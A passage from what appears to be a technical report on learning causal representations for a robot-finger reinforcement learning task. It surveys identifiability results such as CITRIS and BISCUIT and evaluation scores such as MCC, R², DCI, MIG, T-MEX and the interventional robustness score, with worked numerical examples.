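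Temporal information removes the nonlinear distortions here but leaves the rotation. Klindt and colleagues show that a rotation does not affect planning if the costs stay the same under every rotation of the variables. The finger's task does not meet that condition, because a rotation can mix cube position with colour. A distance formula written for positions would then give wrong distances. Within the class of worlds they study, the linear guarantee also holds only for normally distributed variables, so it does not cover a simulator that places cubes uniformly. A well-trained finger also breaks the independence assumption, because its position comes to depend on the cube's.

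Recording the actions makes it possible to learn their effects, provided that the actions vary enough. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study linear dynamics with normally distributed noise, in which the next state is A times the state plus B times the action. They prove that a predictive learner recovers the state and the effects of actions up to one shared rotation or reflection, under two conditions:

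- The least predictable direction of the state must still be more predictable than any nonlinear feature could be. If the predictable shares of variance in two directions are 0.9 and 0.7, this fails, because a nonlinear feature could reach 0.9² = 0.81.
- The action must vary in every direction even when the state is fixed.

A one-variable example shows why the action has to vary independently of the state. Suppose A = 0.5 and B = 1, and the policy always chooses an action equal to 0.3 times the state. The next state is then 0.8 times the current one on average, just as it would be if A = 0.8 and B = 0. An agent that never deviates from such a policy therefore can't learn from its own data whether its actions affect the state.

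The action an agent takes also determines which variables the outcome reveals. Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Curiosity*, note that the result of pushing a block depends on its mass, shape and friction with the ground, whereas the result of a clean grasp and lift depends only on its mass. They reward agents for finding action sequences whose outcomes fall into two clear clusters, and use the cluster a block falls into as its code. This code carries information about mass, which no still image shows, but it only separates light from heavy. It is therefore not an invertible function of mass and falls outside all three classes of recovery.

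### CITRIS: known interventions

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, study a learner that receives a sequence of images together with a list, at each step, of the variables on which somebody intervened. The learner does not know the values that the interventions set. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- Each variable depends only on variables at the previous time step, and these relations do not change over time.
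- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The image determines all the variables, along with any noise that affected it.
- No intervention label is a function of another one, so the interventions do not always come in fixed combinations.

CITRIS divides its codes into one block per variable, plus a leftover block. It predicts each variable's block from all the previous codes and only that variable's intervention label. If a block mixed cube position with colour, it would depend on both labels but be predicted from only one, so CITRIS would predict the next image less well.

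In some causal systems, two variables cannot be separated if every intervention targets both or neither. Lippe and colleagues give the example of a ball whose two coordinates are normally distributed, where any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. Someone who always picks up the cube and drops it elsewhere changes x and y together, so the guarantee covers the cube's position as a whole but not each coordinate separately.

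Even for a single variable, CITRIS recovers only the part that the intervention affects, which Lippe and colleagues call the minimal causal variable. In another of their examples, a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and the intervention transfers it to the same place in the other box. The ball's block then encodes which box it is in, while the leftover block encodes its position within the box. If an experimenter's only intervention swapped the cube between the left and right halves of the stage in this way, the position block would encode which half the cube is in, and its position within that half, which is needed for the finger to touch it, would be encoded elsewhere.

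The ban on effects within a time step is a problem for robots, since a finger can hit a cube and move it between two camera frames. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), CITRIS fails to find the causal graph when such effects are present. A successor, iCITRIS, allows them but requires perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its usual causes. Meeting the assumptions in theory may not be enough either. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), CITRIS failed to recover the true variables from either real or synthetic images, for reasons that remain unclear.

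### BISCUIT: unknown interactions

An agent usually knows what it did but not which variables it affected. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) needs only a record of the action, such as the position of a robot arm. It assumes that each variable has two ways of behaving, selected by a hidden on/off switch. The switch depends on the action and the previous state, so a push can affect a cube only if the robot's finger is close enough to touch it.

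The switches break the rotational symmetry that stopped the learner of unlabelled images from recovering the variables. Suppose two variables have normal noise, and each averages 0 when its switch is off and 1 when it is on. The four combinations of switches give averages of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one coordinate averages 0, 0.71 or 1.41, and the other averages −0.71, 0 or 0.71. One on/off switch can produce only two averages, so the rotated description no longer fits the model.

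BISCUIT guarantees recovery up to the elementwise nonlinear class. This requires that the model fit the data perfectly, that no switch be a function of another, and that the effect of switching vary sufficiently in one of two ways. The switch may change the shape of a variable's distribution, for example by making it more spread out, or its effect may depend on the previous state in a different way for each variable. The effect of a collision often varies in the second way, because it depends on the object's own position and velocity. As in CITRIS, the image must also determine the variables, and the variables must not affect one another within a step.

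The number of distinct actions can be small. With m actions, each variable has an on/off pattern of length m. Patterns that never change are useless, and a pattern and its exact reverse count as one. This leaves 2^(m−1) − 1 usable patterns, so four actions are enough for up to seven variables, and five for up to fifteen. Lippe and colleagues give the equivalent formula of ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions for K variables, where the brackets mean rounding down. This number can rise steeply if the effect of an action depends on the state.

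The BISCUIT experiment with a three-fingered robot and a cube in CausalWorld is close to the running example. The cube's position, velocity and rotation all respond to the same touches, so the researchers counted them as one block. They also gave the motor angles to the part of the model that reconstructs the image, so the codes did not need to represent the robot. The effect of a collision depends on the speed and direction of the fingers, so collisions are not really on/off events, but BISCUIT still separated the cube's block from the colours and the friction. Because the block was treated as a whole, this result does not show that BISCUIT found separate codes for x and y.

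*CausalWAM* (2026) aims to recover only the variables on which the data-generating policy depends, as one block that excludes the nuisance variables, without separating the variables within it. This is a reasonable target for an encoder that feeds a policy head, but if the data-generating policy used colour as a shortcut, colour belongs in the block too.

### Codes as measurements

Whether a block is good enough depends on how it is used. Yao and colleagues make this precise by treating codes as measurements of hidden variables. In their measurement model, each code or block is a function of certain true variables, called its parents. A code measures a variable exclusively if that variable is its only parent, and directly if it also equals that variable. The measurements are causally valid for a calculation if replacing the true variables with the codes leaves the result unchanged.

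Codes that recover variables up to permutation and rescaling, the strictest class of recovery, can still give the wrong effect size. Suppose each newton of force moves the cube 2 centimetres, one code equals half the force, and another equals three times the displacement. Regressing the displacement code on the force code gives a slope of 3/0.5 × 2 = 12 instead of 2. Yao and colleagues conclude that calculating an effect size needs direct measurements of both the cause and the outcome. Some other measures of causal influence, such as mutual information, do not change under an invertible recoding.

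Adjusting for confounders is more forgiving. Suppose an operator chose how hard to push after looking at the cube's position and the roughness of the floor, both of which also affect how far the cube moves. To estimate the effect of the push T on the distance Y, an analyst compares pushes under the same conditions W and averages over those conditions:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E_W[ E(Y | W, T = t) ]

If position and roughness each have two values, there are four conditions. A code that mixes the two variables invertibly only renames these conditions, so the average stays the same. The proof by Yao and colleagues also covers continuous variables. But it concerns the formula, so an analyst who fits a straight line to a curved code may still leave some confounding in place.

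The block must also mix the right variables. In a simulation, Yao and colleagues took a code that measured only the confounder and added small amounts of two other variables, both downstream of the outcome. The altered code still predicted the confounder well, but adjusting for it gave a more biased estimate of the effect.

Choosing actions is more like adjustment than like measuring an effect. If the codes are an invertible function of the relevant variables, every policy that uses the variables has an exact counterpart that uses the codes. A block of codes that mixes the variables can therefore support the best policy, provided the policy head learns to undo the mixing. Interpreting a particular code, or changing one variable by editing one code, requires a separate code for each variable.

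### Four variables with two degrees of freedom

All these definitions take a list of true variables as given. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to show that there may be no single correct list. Current flows through a resistor, and instruments record the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))
V = IR

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes the material. If R₀ is 100 ohms, T₀ is 20 degrees and α is 0.004 per degree, then at 45 degrees the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes gives 11 volts. Anyone can measure all four quantities separately, but nobody can vary all four separately. Joshi and colleagues define the effective dimensionality as the number of variables minus the number of independent constraints, which is 4 − 2 = 2. (A thermostat that made temperature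 and current correlated would not reduce this number, because each could still vary while the other stayed fixed.)

An encoder that outputs only T and I loses no information, because the laws determine R and V from them. The same is true of one that outputs R and V, because I = V/R and the resistance gives the temperature. As long as some current flows, five of the six possible pairs determine all four quantities. The exception is T and R, which contain no information about the current. Counting recovered variables would not distinguish T and R from the other pairs, because all six would score two out of four.

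Interventions do not single out one list either. An experimenter can set V with a voltage source or I with a current source, and the other quantity then follows. Neither source can change V while both I and R stay fixed. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and that nobody can determine it from the representation.

The finger raises a similar problem. Its joint angles determine where the fingertip is, so a list that includes both is redundant. If an encoder outputs the fingertip's coordinates instead of the angles, the policy can still use them to compute the distance to the cube, but information is lost when different poses put the fingertip in the same place. That loss matters unless the policy head gets the joint angles separately, as it did in the experiment by Träuble and colleagues.

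## Scores that compare learned codes with the true variables

A simulator records the true variables behind every image it renders, so an experimenter can run n images through the encoder and compare the m codes with the d true variables. The result is a score, usually between 0 and 1, and computing it requires no policy head. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden variables and found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R² and two on DCI. These scores measure different properties, and all of them can be badly wrong under conditions that are common in reinforcement learning.

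### Four scores and how to compute them

R² measures informativeness. The experimenter trains a probe to predict each variable from all the codes, using perhaps 80% of the images, and then computes on the remaining images

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σ(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² / Σ(sⱼ − s̄ⱼ)²

where sⱼ is the true value, ŝⱼ is the probe's prediction and s̄ⱼ is the average true value. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative value. The overall score is the average over the variables. With a linear probe, R² suits the affine class of recovery, so it cannot distinguish separate codes from mixed ones: the codes x + y + 5 and x − y score 1, just as 2x and −y do.

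MCC measures whether each variable has a code of its own:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σⱼ |corr(sⱼ, z_π(j))|

Here π pairs each variable with a different code. The experimenter calculates the absolute correlation between every variable and every code, finds the pairing with the largest total, and averages over its pairs. Pearson correlation suits codes that are rescaled copies of the variables. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values, so it also equals 1 between, for example, x and x³. If x and y are independent with equal variance, the codes x + y and x − y have an MCC of 0.71.

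*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces MCC to 2016 work by Hyvärinen and Morioka and describes a second use for it when the true variables are unknown. Researchers then compute MCC between the codes from two training runs with different random starts. A high value shows that the runs agree, but both could have learned the same shortcut. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to test claims that single variables are recovered and R² to test claims that a group is recovered as a whole.

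DCI, which Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced, consists of separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The experimenter trains one probe per variable and records rᵢⱼ, the importance of code i for predicting variable j. In a linear probe, this is the size of the code's weight. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it reflects how often the trees split on that code. The calculation for code i turns its importances into shares and measures how concentrated they are:

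pᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ / Σₖ rᵢₖ
Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ), where H(pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_d pᵢⱼ

H is the entropy, with logarithms to base d, so it runs from 0 for a code that matters for one variable to 1 for a code that matters equally for all of them. If a code has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for two variables, its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, and its disentanglement is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53. Adding three variables to which the code contributes nothing would change the base from 2 to 5 and raise its score to 0.80. Disentanglement scores from tasks with different numbers of variables are therefore not comparable.

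The overall disentanglement score is an average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each code's share of the total importance, so a code that predicts nothing gets little weight. Completeness applies the same calculation to each variable, with logarithms to base m, and is 1 if only one code is used to predict the variable. Eastwood and Williams measure informativeness by the prediction error, where lower is better, though other researchers often convert it to a score like R².

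The choice of probe changes the results. Eastwood and Williams compared several encoders on images of a teapot with varying orientation and colour. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, had a disentanglement score of 0.29 with a linear probe and 0.50 with a random forest. With the linear probe, InfoGAN, a neural network that learns to generate images, had a lower prediction error than a variational autoencoder (0.23 against 0.37), but with the random forest its error was higher (0.13 against 0.09).

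The mutual information gap, or MIG, measures whether one code carries much more information about a variable than any other code does:

MIG = (1/d) · Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; z₍₁₎) − I(sⱼ; z₍₂₎)] / H(sⱼ)

I is mutual information, the amount of information a code carries about a variable. For each variable, z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the codes that carry the most and second most information about it, and H(sⱼ) is the variable's entropy. If half the cubes are red and half are blue, colour has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best code carries 0.9 bits about colour and the next best carries 0.2, the gap is 0.7. For continuous variables, experimenters usually sort the values into bins first.

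MIG is closer to a measure of completeness than of disentanglement, though people often use it as a disentanglement score. If two codes both copy the colour exactly, the gap for colour is 0, even though neither code depends on anything else. A single code with four values, one for each combination of left or right and red or blue, has the maximum gap for both variables if the other codes are empty.

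### Why correlation between the variables matters

Suppose a and b are two true variables with variance 1, and an encoder outputs the codes 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b. If ρ is the correlation between a and b, the correlation between a and the first code is

(0.8 + 0.6ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)

By symmetry, b has the same correlation with the second code, so this is also the MCC. It equals 0.80 when a and b are uncorrelated, and 1.34/1.365 = 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9. Only the test images differ between the two cases, not the encoder. The MCC rises because when a and b are almost equal, any positive mixture of them is almost equal to a.

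An encoder that outputs a + b twice has a worse defect, because nobody can recover a and b from it. Its scores also rise with the correlation:

| Correlation between a and b | MCC, codes 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b | MCC, code a + b twice | R², code a + b twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Joshi and colleagues derive the general formula. For symmetric mixtures such as the first pair of codes, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches +1 or −1, with a minimum in between. Yao and colleagues state that MCC gives such mixtures the highest possible score when the variables are causally related, but under the formula, MCC reaches that score only in the limit.

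The last column of the table concerns R², which Joshi and colleagues recommend for correlated variables. The recommendation holds only for encoders that mix the variables without losing information. A linear probe can undo the mixing, so R² is 1 at every correlation. Yao and colleagues also show that R² can mislead when an encoder loses information. In their example, the code contains only one variable, s₁, and a second variable is s₂ = c·s₁ + noise. If the noise is small, the R² for s₂ can approach 1, although the code contains nothing about s₂ beyond what can be predicted from s₁.

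### Stress tests with constructed encoders

To study such failures systematically, Joshi and colleagues constructed encoders instead of training them. They drew true variables from a chosen distribution and calculated the codes directly, by rescaling the variables, bending them, mixing them, dropping some or adding extra codes. Most experiments used five variables and 1,000 samples, averaged over five random seeds. Since the researchers knew exactly what each encoder preserved, they could attribute any misleading score to the score itself and not to poor training. They wanted a score to have four properties:

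- It depends on the encoder and not on the correlations between the true variables.
- It is 1 if the encoder recovers everything that can vary freely, and less than 1 otherwise.
- It stays the same when an encoder has more codes but recovers the same variables in the same sense.
- It is close to 0 for codes that contain no information about the variables.

None of the scores they tested had all four properties. On the first property, disentanglement had the opposite fault to MCC, dropping almost to 0 for encoders that mixed the variables even moderately, which makes them hard to distinguish from encoders that recovered nothing. When the variables were independent and each had its own code, MIG was about 0.8 rather than 1. With the same encoder, it fell to about 0.2 as the correlation between the variables rose to 0.99. MIG is defined by the gap between the best and second-best code for a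 variable. If position and colour are correlated, the colour code also carries information about position, so the gap shrinks.

To test the second property, Joshi and colleagues started with ten variables and dropped them one at a time. MCC stayed at 1.0 even with a single code left, because their version averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by the number of true variables would have given 0.1 in that case. R² fell in proportion to the number of variables dropped, as it should when the variables are independent.

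Their results for disentanglement are less consistent. They prove that with unlimited data it stays at 1 however many independent variables the encoder drops. No code is important for predicting a missing variable, so that variable has no weight in the average. But in one of their plots, disentanglement falls steadily, probably because many tree-based probes rescale the importances for each variable to add up to 1, even when the probe predicts nothing. The last remaining code would then seem equally important for all ten variables and score 0. In either case, disentanglement does not reliably show whether a variable is missing.

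Dropping a variable can also be harmless. When one variable was the cube of another, R² and disentanglement stayed near 1 after the encoder dropped it. When the redundant variable depended on two others, as voltage does in the circuit example, both scores fell even though the encoder had lost no information. A probe flexible enough to learn the relation would correct R². For the robot finger, the simplest precaution is to leave the fingertip's position off a list of variables that already includes the joint angles.

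For the third property, the results depended on the kind of extra codes. Adding rescaled copies of the variables affected none of the main scores. When Joshi and colleagues replaced each variable with several codes that only determine it jointly, such as its sine and cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many codes as variables to about 0.65 with ten times as many. The codes still determined every variable, and disentanglement stayed near 1. When every code was a linear mixture of all the variables, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as variables to about 0.80 with ten times as many. One plausible reason is that with more mixtures available, a probe can rely on the few that happen to be close to a single variable. R² fell sharply when the extra codes were nonlinear functions of several variables, although the original codes still contained all the information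 about the variables.

The fourth property fails for MCC because of chance. With n samples, the correlation between a variable and pure noise is typically about 1/√n away from 0, and MCC selects the pairing with the largest accidental correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate the result as roughly √(2 ln m / n). They report these values for random codes when there are as many codes as variables:

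| Codes divided by samples (m/n) | Estimate from the formula | MCC for pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

They conclude that MCC is unreliable once m/n exceeds about 0.1. An encoder with 64 codes and 500 labelled images exceeds that threshold, with a ratio of 0.128. R² stayed close to 0 for noise throughout, because a probe that fits accidental patterns in its training images predicts held-out images poorly.

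The threshold is only a rough guide because the formula depends on ln m / n, not m/n. The table's estimates are all for ten codes. For 1,000 codes and 2,000 images, the formula gives 0.08. The figure of 0.83 looks too high for ten codes and 20 images, where chance would produce about 0.4. That figure would make more sense if the researchers had computed MCC on a held-out fifth of the images. An experimenter can avoid the issue by scoring random codes, using the same numbers of codes, variables and images as the real test.

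More data removes the inflation from noise, but not the effects of correlation, missing variables or extra codes, because those come from how the scores are defined. A probe that learns a complicated relation only with more data is a partial exception. In most cases MCC needed about 100 samples to stabilize, while R² for nonlinear codes and disentanglement needed about 500. MIG returned no value with 50 samples.

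These experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often it does with trained encoders. All the constructed encoders were deterministic, whereas a variational autoencoder outputs a distribution for each image. The true variables were continuous, so the results do not directly cover discrete variables, such as whether a cube is red or blue. The study of correlation covered only linear relationships.

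### T-MEX: testing what each code depends on

Yao and colleagues designed T-MEX, short for test-based measurement exclusivity, for variables that are causally related. It relies on conditional independence. A code is conditionally independent of a variable if, among images in which all the other variables have the same values, the code and the variable are unrelated. The procedure has four steps:

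1. Write down a matrix V of the expected relations, with a 1 where a code should depend on a variable and a 0 elsewhere.
2. For every pair, test the hypothesis that the code is independent of the variable given all the other variables.
3. Build a second matrix, Ŵ, with a 1 where the test rejects independence and a 0 where it does not.
4. Count the entries in which V and Ŵ differ.

The count is the score. It is a number of errors, so lower is better and 0 means full agreement.

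Take the variables a and b again, with a correlation of 0.9, and suppose that code 1 should measure only a and code 2 only b. If the codes really are a and b, code 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with b. But among images with the same a, code 1 is constant, so it has no remaining relation to b. With the mixed codes, code 1 still changes with b when a is fixed. Tests that make no errors therefore give:

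| Pair | Expected (V) | Ŵ for codes a and b | Ŵ for codes 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 and a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code 1 and b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code 2 and a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code 2 and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T-MEX | | 0 | 2 |

The mixed codes get 2 here, the same as they would if a and b were independent, while their MCC is 0.98.

Real tests do make errors, so even a perfect encoder will not always score 0. Let α be the largest probability that a test rejects independence when it holds, and let β, the power, be the smallest probability that it rejects independence when it does not hold. If the encoder matches V, Yao and colleagues show that

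expected T-MEX ≤ α × (number of 0s in V) + (1 − β) × (number of 1s in V)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the bound for the two-variable case is 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. With perfect power, it is 0.1. The proof assumes that each test uses its own samples. Yao and colleagues recommend a standard correction for multiple testing when many tests use the same samples.

Low power can let a bad encoder get a good score. If the tests detect the contributions with weight 0.8 but miss those with weight 0.6, the mixed codes score 0. Correlation makes this more likely, because fixing b leaves little variation in a. At a correlation of 0.9, 19% of a's variance remains, and at 0.99 only 2% does. T-MEX therefore needs the most data when the variables are correlated, which is the case Yao and colleagues designed it for. They also note that for continuous variables no valid test has power against every kind of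 dependence. With a very large sample, a tiny contribution from the wrong variable counts as a full error, because T-MEX records whether a code depends on a variable but not how strongly.

Yao and colleagues tried T-MEX on their simulation's code for the confounder, which should have excluded two other hidden variables. Across 50 data sets of 4,096 samples, the average T-MEX was 1.18 after 51 training steps and 0.12 after full training, close to the 0.1 that a perfect code could reach. It was 2.00 for the altered code, which had a little of the other two variables mixed in, although the R² for the confounder was still 0.94. R² would also have been misleading for the fully trained code, because all three variables were correlated and R² was 0.75 and 0.80 for the two that the code excluded.

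An algorithm can find the correct causal graph among codes that don't match the true variables, so checking the graph can't replace comparing the codes with those variables. Yao and colleagues generated 100 systems of three variables in which one code mixed two of the variables, and a standard algorithm still found the correct graph in 77 of the systems.

Joshi and colleagues included T-MEX in their stress tests, reversed so that high values were good. With a perfect encoder and at least five variables, it stayed near its best value at every correlation. It returned no value when there were only two variables or few samples. Their overall verdicts were:

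| Score | Unaffected by correlation | Detects what is missing | Unaffected by extra codes | Near its worst value for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| R² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Disentanglement (DCI) | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | No | No | Partly |

T-MEX has difficulty with redundant variables. If the list of variables contains both the joint angles and the fingertip's position, fixing the angles also fixes the fingertip's position. That position then has no variation left to test, so T-MEX cannot show that any code depends on it.

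### The policy creates correlations

Collecting test images by running a trained agent almost always produces correlated variables, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this problem policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent gets a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. If it moves at random, it has to remember the signal. Once it has learned the shortest routes, it always takes one path after green and the other after purple, so its location alone is enough to tell which signal it received.

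Suppose an encoder with a memory keeps the location and discards the signal. On data from the trained agent, a probe could predict the signal with an R² of 1 from the first step onwards. If the experimenter instead sets the location and the signal independently, R² is 0. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives a similar example of an agent that must fetch a key before it opens a door. Seeing a trained agent at the door is good evidence that it has the key, unless the experimenter placed it there.

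Agents learn to depend on such correlations. Suau and colleagues added ice to the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. They trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from data collected by the current policy. Performance on the icy maze improved at first, then declined as the agents settled on their preferred routes. DQN, which also learns from stored data collected by earlier policies, did well in both mazes when it stored 100,000 steps, but declined on the icy one when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze but not in the task with the key. All of these tasks were small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic tasks.

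Once trained, the finger ends most episodes at the cube, so the fingertip's position in the final images predicts the cube's. If a fingertip coordinate equals the cube's coordinate plus an independent error with a fifth of the cube coordinate's standard deviation, the R² for predicting the cube from the fingertip is 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96. An encoder that tracks only the joints would then appear to track the cube almost perfectly.

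This correlation grows as the policy improves, so MCC can rise even when the encoder is frozen. With the mixed codes from the earlier example, MCC recomputed on fresh data from the agent could rise from 0.80 to 0.98, which would look like progress in the encoder.

### A procedure for reporting scores

The following procedure deals with most of these problems. Joshi and colleagues recommend its second and third steps, as well as using several scores when there are more codes than variables.

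1. Sample the test states independently of the policy. For the finger, draw the joint angles, cube position and colour separately, discard physically impossible combinations such as a finger inside the cube, and render the rest. Report the correlations that remain. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, offer simulated scenes, some with robots, that let the user configure the causal graph from which the variables come.
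2. Report a null-encoder baseline. Replace the codes with random numbers, keep m, n and d the same, and compute every score again. An MCC of 0.6 means little if random codes get 0.5.
3. Match the dimensions. Compare encoders that have the same number of codes, or add a control of the same size, because extra codes can raise disentanglement and lower MCC without any change in what the encoder recovers.
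4. Report several scores, and give R² for each variable separately. If an encoder recovers six of the finger task's seven variables perfectly and misses one of the cube's coordinates, its average R² is still 0.86. State the type of probe for R² and DCI, and the test, significance level and sample size for T-MEX.

A drawback of independent sampling is that it may produce combinations absent from the encoder's training data. If R² is high on the agent's own images but low on the independent ones, the encoder may have relied on a correlation, or it may track the variable but represent it differently in unfamiliar scenes. Training a second probe on the independent images helps distinguish these cases. If this probe predicts the cube's position well on held-out images of the same kind, the codes still contain the position but represent it differently. If it predicts poorly despite having enough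 data and flexibility, the codes do not contain the position in those scenes.

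## Testing an encoder by changing one variable at a time

The scores in the previous section compare codes with true variables across a whole set of images, so correlations in that set can distort the scores. An experimenter who controls the simulator can test the encoder more directly by rendering a scene twice, changing only one variable between the renders, and checking which codes change. Any difference in the codes must come from that variable.

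### Two results that a good encoder needs

For the robot finger, the experimenter might generate a few thousand scenes, with joint angles, cube positions and colours chosen independently. Each scene needs three images: the original, one with the cube moved by 1 centimetre, and one with the cube repainted but not moved. Subtracting the original image's codes from those of the other two shows how much each code changed. Dividing each difference by that code's standard deviation over all the scenes makes codes on different scales comparable.

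The encoder's codes must change when a relevant variable changes, and the codes that carry the relevant variables must stay the same when a nuisance variable changes. A useless encoder can easily meet one of these requirements without the other. An encoder that gives the same output for every image meets the second, because its codes never change with colour, and an encoder that copies the whole image meets the first, because its codes change whenever the cube moves.

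A code can respond to a variable without determining its value. If x is the cube's position relative to the centre of the stage, the code x² changes with almost every movement, but it is the same 3 centimetres to the left of centre as 3 centimetres to the right. No probe using that code could tell the two positions apart, so adding a probe to the test reveals the problem.

Movement under a nuisance change also does not prove that the encoder has lost information. The rotated codes described earlier all move when the cube is repainted, yet a simple formula still recovers its position exactly. The experimenter can fit a probe for position on scenes with many colours, repaint the cube, and measure how far the probe's estimate moves. The result is in centimetres, so it can be compared directly with the precision the task requires. An error of a millimetre will not stop the finger from touching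 the cube, but an error of 5 centimetres probably will.

### From single comparisons to a score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, proposed the interventional robustness score (IRS), which turns many such comparisons into one number. The experimenter chooses a group of codes L, a group of variables I that those codes should track, and a group of nuisance variables J that should not affect them. The calculation has four steps:

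1. Set the variables in I to some values g_I and take the average codes. Then set the nuisance variables to values g_J as well, and take the average again. The distance d between the two averages is the post-interventional disagreement: PIDA = d( E[Z_L | do(G_I = g_I)], E[Z_L | do(G_I = g_I, G_J = g_J)] ).
2. Find the largest disagreement that any choice of g_J can cause while g_I stays the same.
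3. Average this worst case over the values of g_I, weighting each value by how often it occurs. Suter and colleagues call the result EMPIDA(L | I, J).
4. Divide by the greatest distance between the overall average codes and the average codes for any setting of all the variables, and subtract the result from 1.

IRS = 1 − EMPIDA(L | I, J) / EMPIDA(L | ∅, all variables)

A score of 1 means that changing the nuisance variables never moves the codes. A score of 0 means that changing only the nuisance variables can move the codes as far as changing all the variables can.

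Suppose position x and colour c are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the encoder outputs the single code z = x + 0.2c. With x set to 1, the average code is 1.1, because half the cubes have c = 1. Also setting c to 0 gives 1.0, and setting it to 1 gives 1.2, so the disagreement is 0.1 either way. The disagreement is also 0.1 when x is set to 0, so the average worst case is 0.1. The overall average code is 0.6, and the most extreme codes, 0 and 1.2, are both 0.6 away from it. The score is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83.

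Suter and colleagues compare the score to R², with the difference that it measures the worst deviation instead of the typical one. The two can disagree completely. Suppose one cube in a thousand is gold, and the code equals x for every other cube but is stuck at 0.5 for gold ones. The R² for position is 0.999, because the errors are so rare. The IRS is 0.001, because painting a cube gold moves the code almost as far as anything can. Which number matters more depends on whether the agent will ever meet gold cubes. (The score can also fall below 0. If the code swapped left and right for gold cubes, it would be close to −1.)

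### Estimating the score from recorded images

Suter and colleagues also give a way to estimate the score from labeled, recorded images when new interventions can't be run. Selecting the images where x is 1 is not a valid substitute for setting x to 1 when the variables are correlated.

In the script from the start of this report, a coin makes position and colour agree 90% of the time. Among images with x = 1, 90% also have c = 1, so their average code is 1.18. A blue cube on the right has the code 1.0, which is 0.18 away from that average. The distance is the same for x = 0, so the score is 1 − 0.18/0.6 = 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the same encoder before.

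The remedy is the adjustment for confounders described earlier, which here weights each colour by how often it occurs overall:

E[Z_L | do(G_I = g_I)] = Σ p(g_rest) · E[Z_L | g_I, g_rest]

Here g_rest is the values of all the other variables, and the sum runs over every combination of them. For x = 1 this gives 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1, and the score returns to 0.83. In practice, the experimenter gives each image a weight. Out of 1,000 images, about 450 show a red cube on the right and 50 show a blue one. Weighting each of these red-cube images by 1/900 and each blue-cube image by 1/100 gives each colour half the total weight.

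The weights correct the bias but make the estimate noisier, since 50 images now count as much as 450. If position and colour always agreed, there would be no blue cubes on the right and no weighting could help. Continuous variables also have to be divided into bins, and seven variables with ten bins each have 10 million combinations. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of images, but the number of images needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Suter and colleagues report that the estimate usually works well when I and J contain up to three variables each.

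The adjustment relies on Suter and colleagues' assumption that the variables do not cause one another. The variables may still share a cause, such as the coin, or a 3D printer that can print certain shapes only in some colours. If position caused colour, setting x to 1 would turn 90% of the cubes red, the average code after the intervention would be 1.18, and the correct score would be 0.70. The recorded images would look the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to know how the script works to choose between the two calculations.

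Moving objects can break this assumption. A finger that pushes a cube changes the cube's position a moment later, and a cube held by a robot moves with its gripper. If the experimenter sets the finger's position and lets the simulation run, the cube may move too, but the adjustment formula leaves the distribution of cube positions unchanged. The experimenter can avoid this problem by putting both the finger and the cube in the group I, so that the calculation fixes both, or by setting both in the simulator and rendering the image before the physics runs.

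### What the score found, and what it misses

Suter and colleagues trained five variants of the variational autoencoder, each with ten codes, on images of objects that varied in shape, scale, orientation and two position coordinates. They compared the IRS with three other scores, including feature importance and the mutual information score. Feature importance is Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score. The mutual information score, from Ridgeway and Mozer, is high for codes that share information with only one variable.

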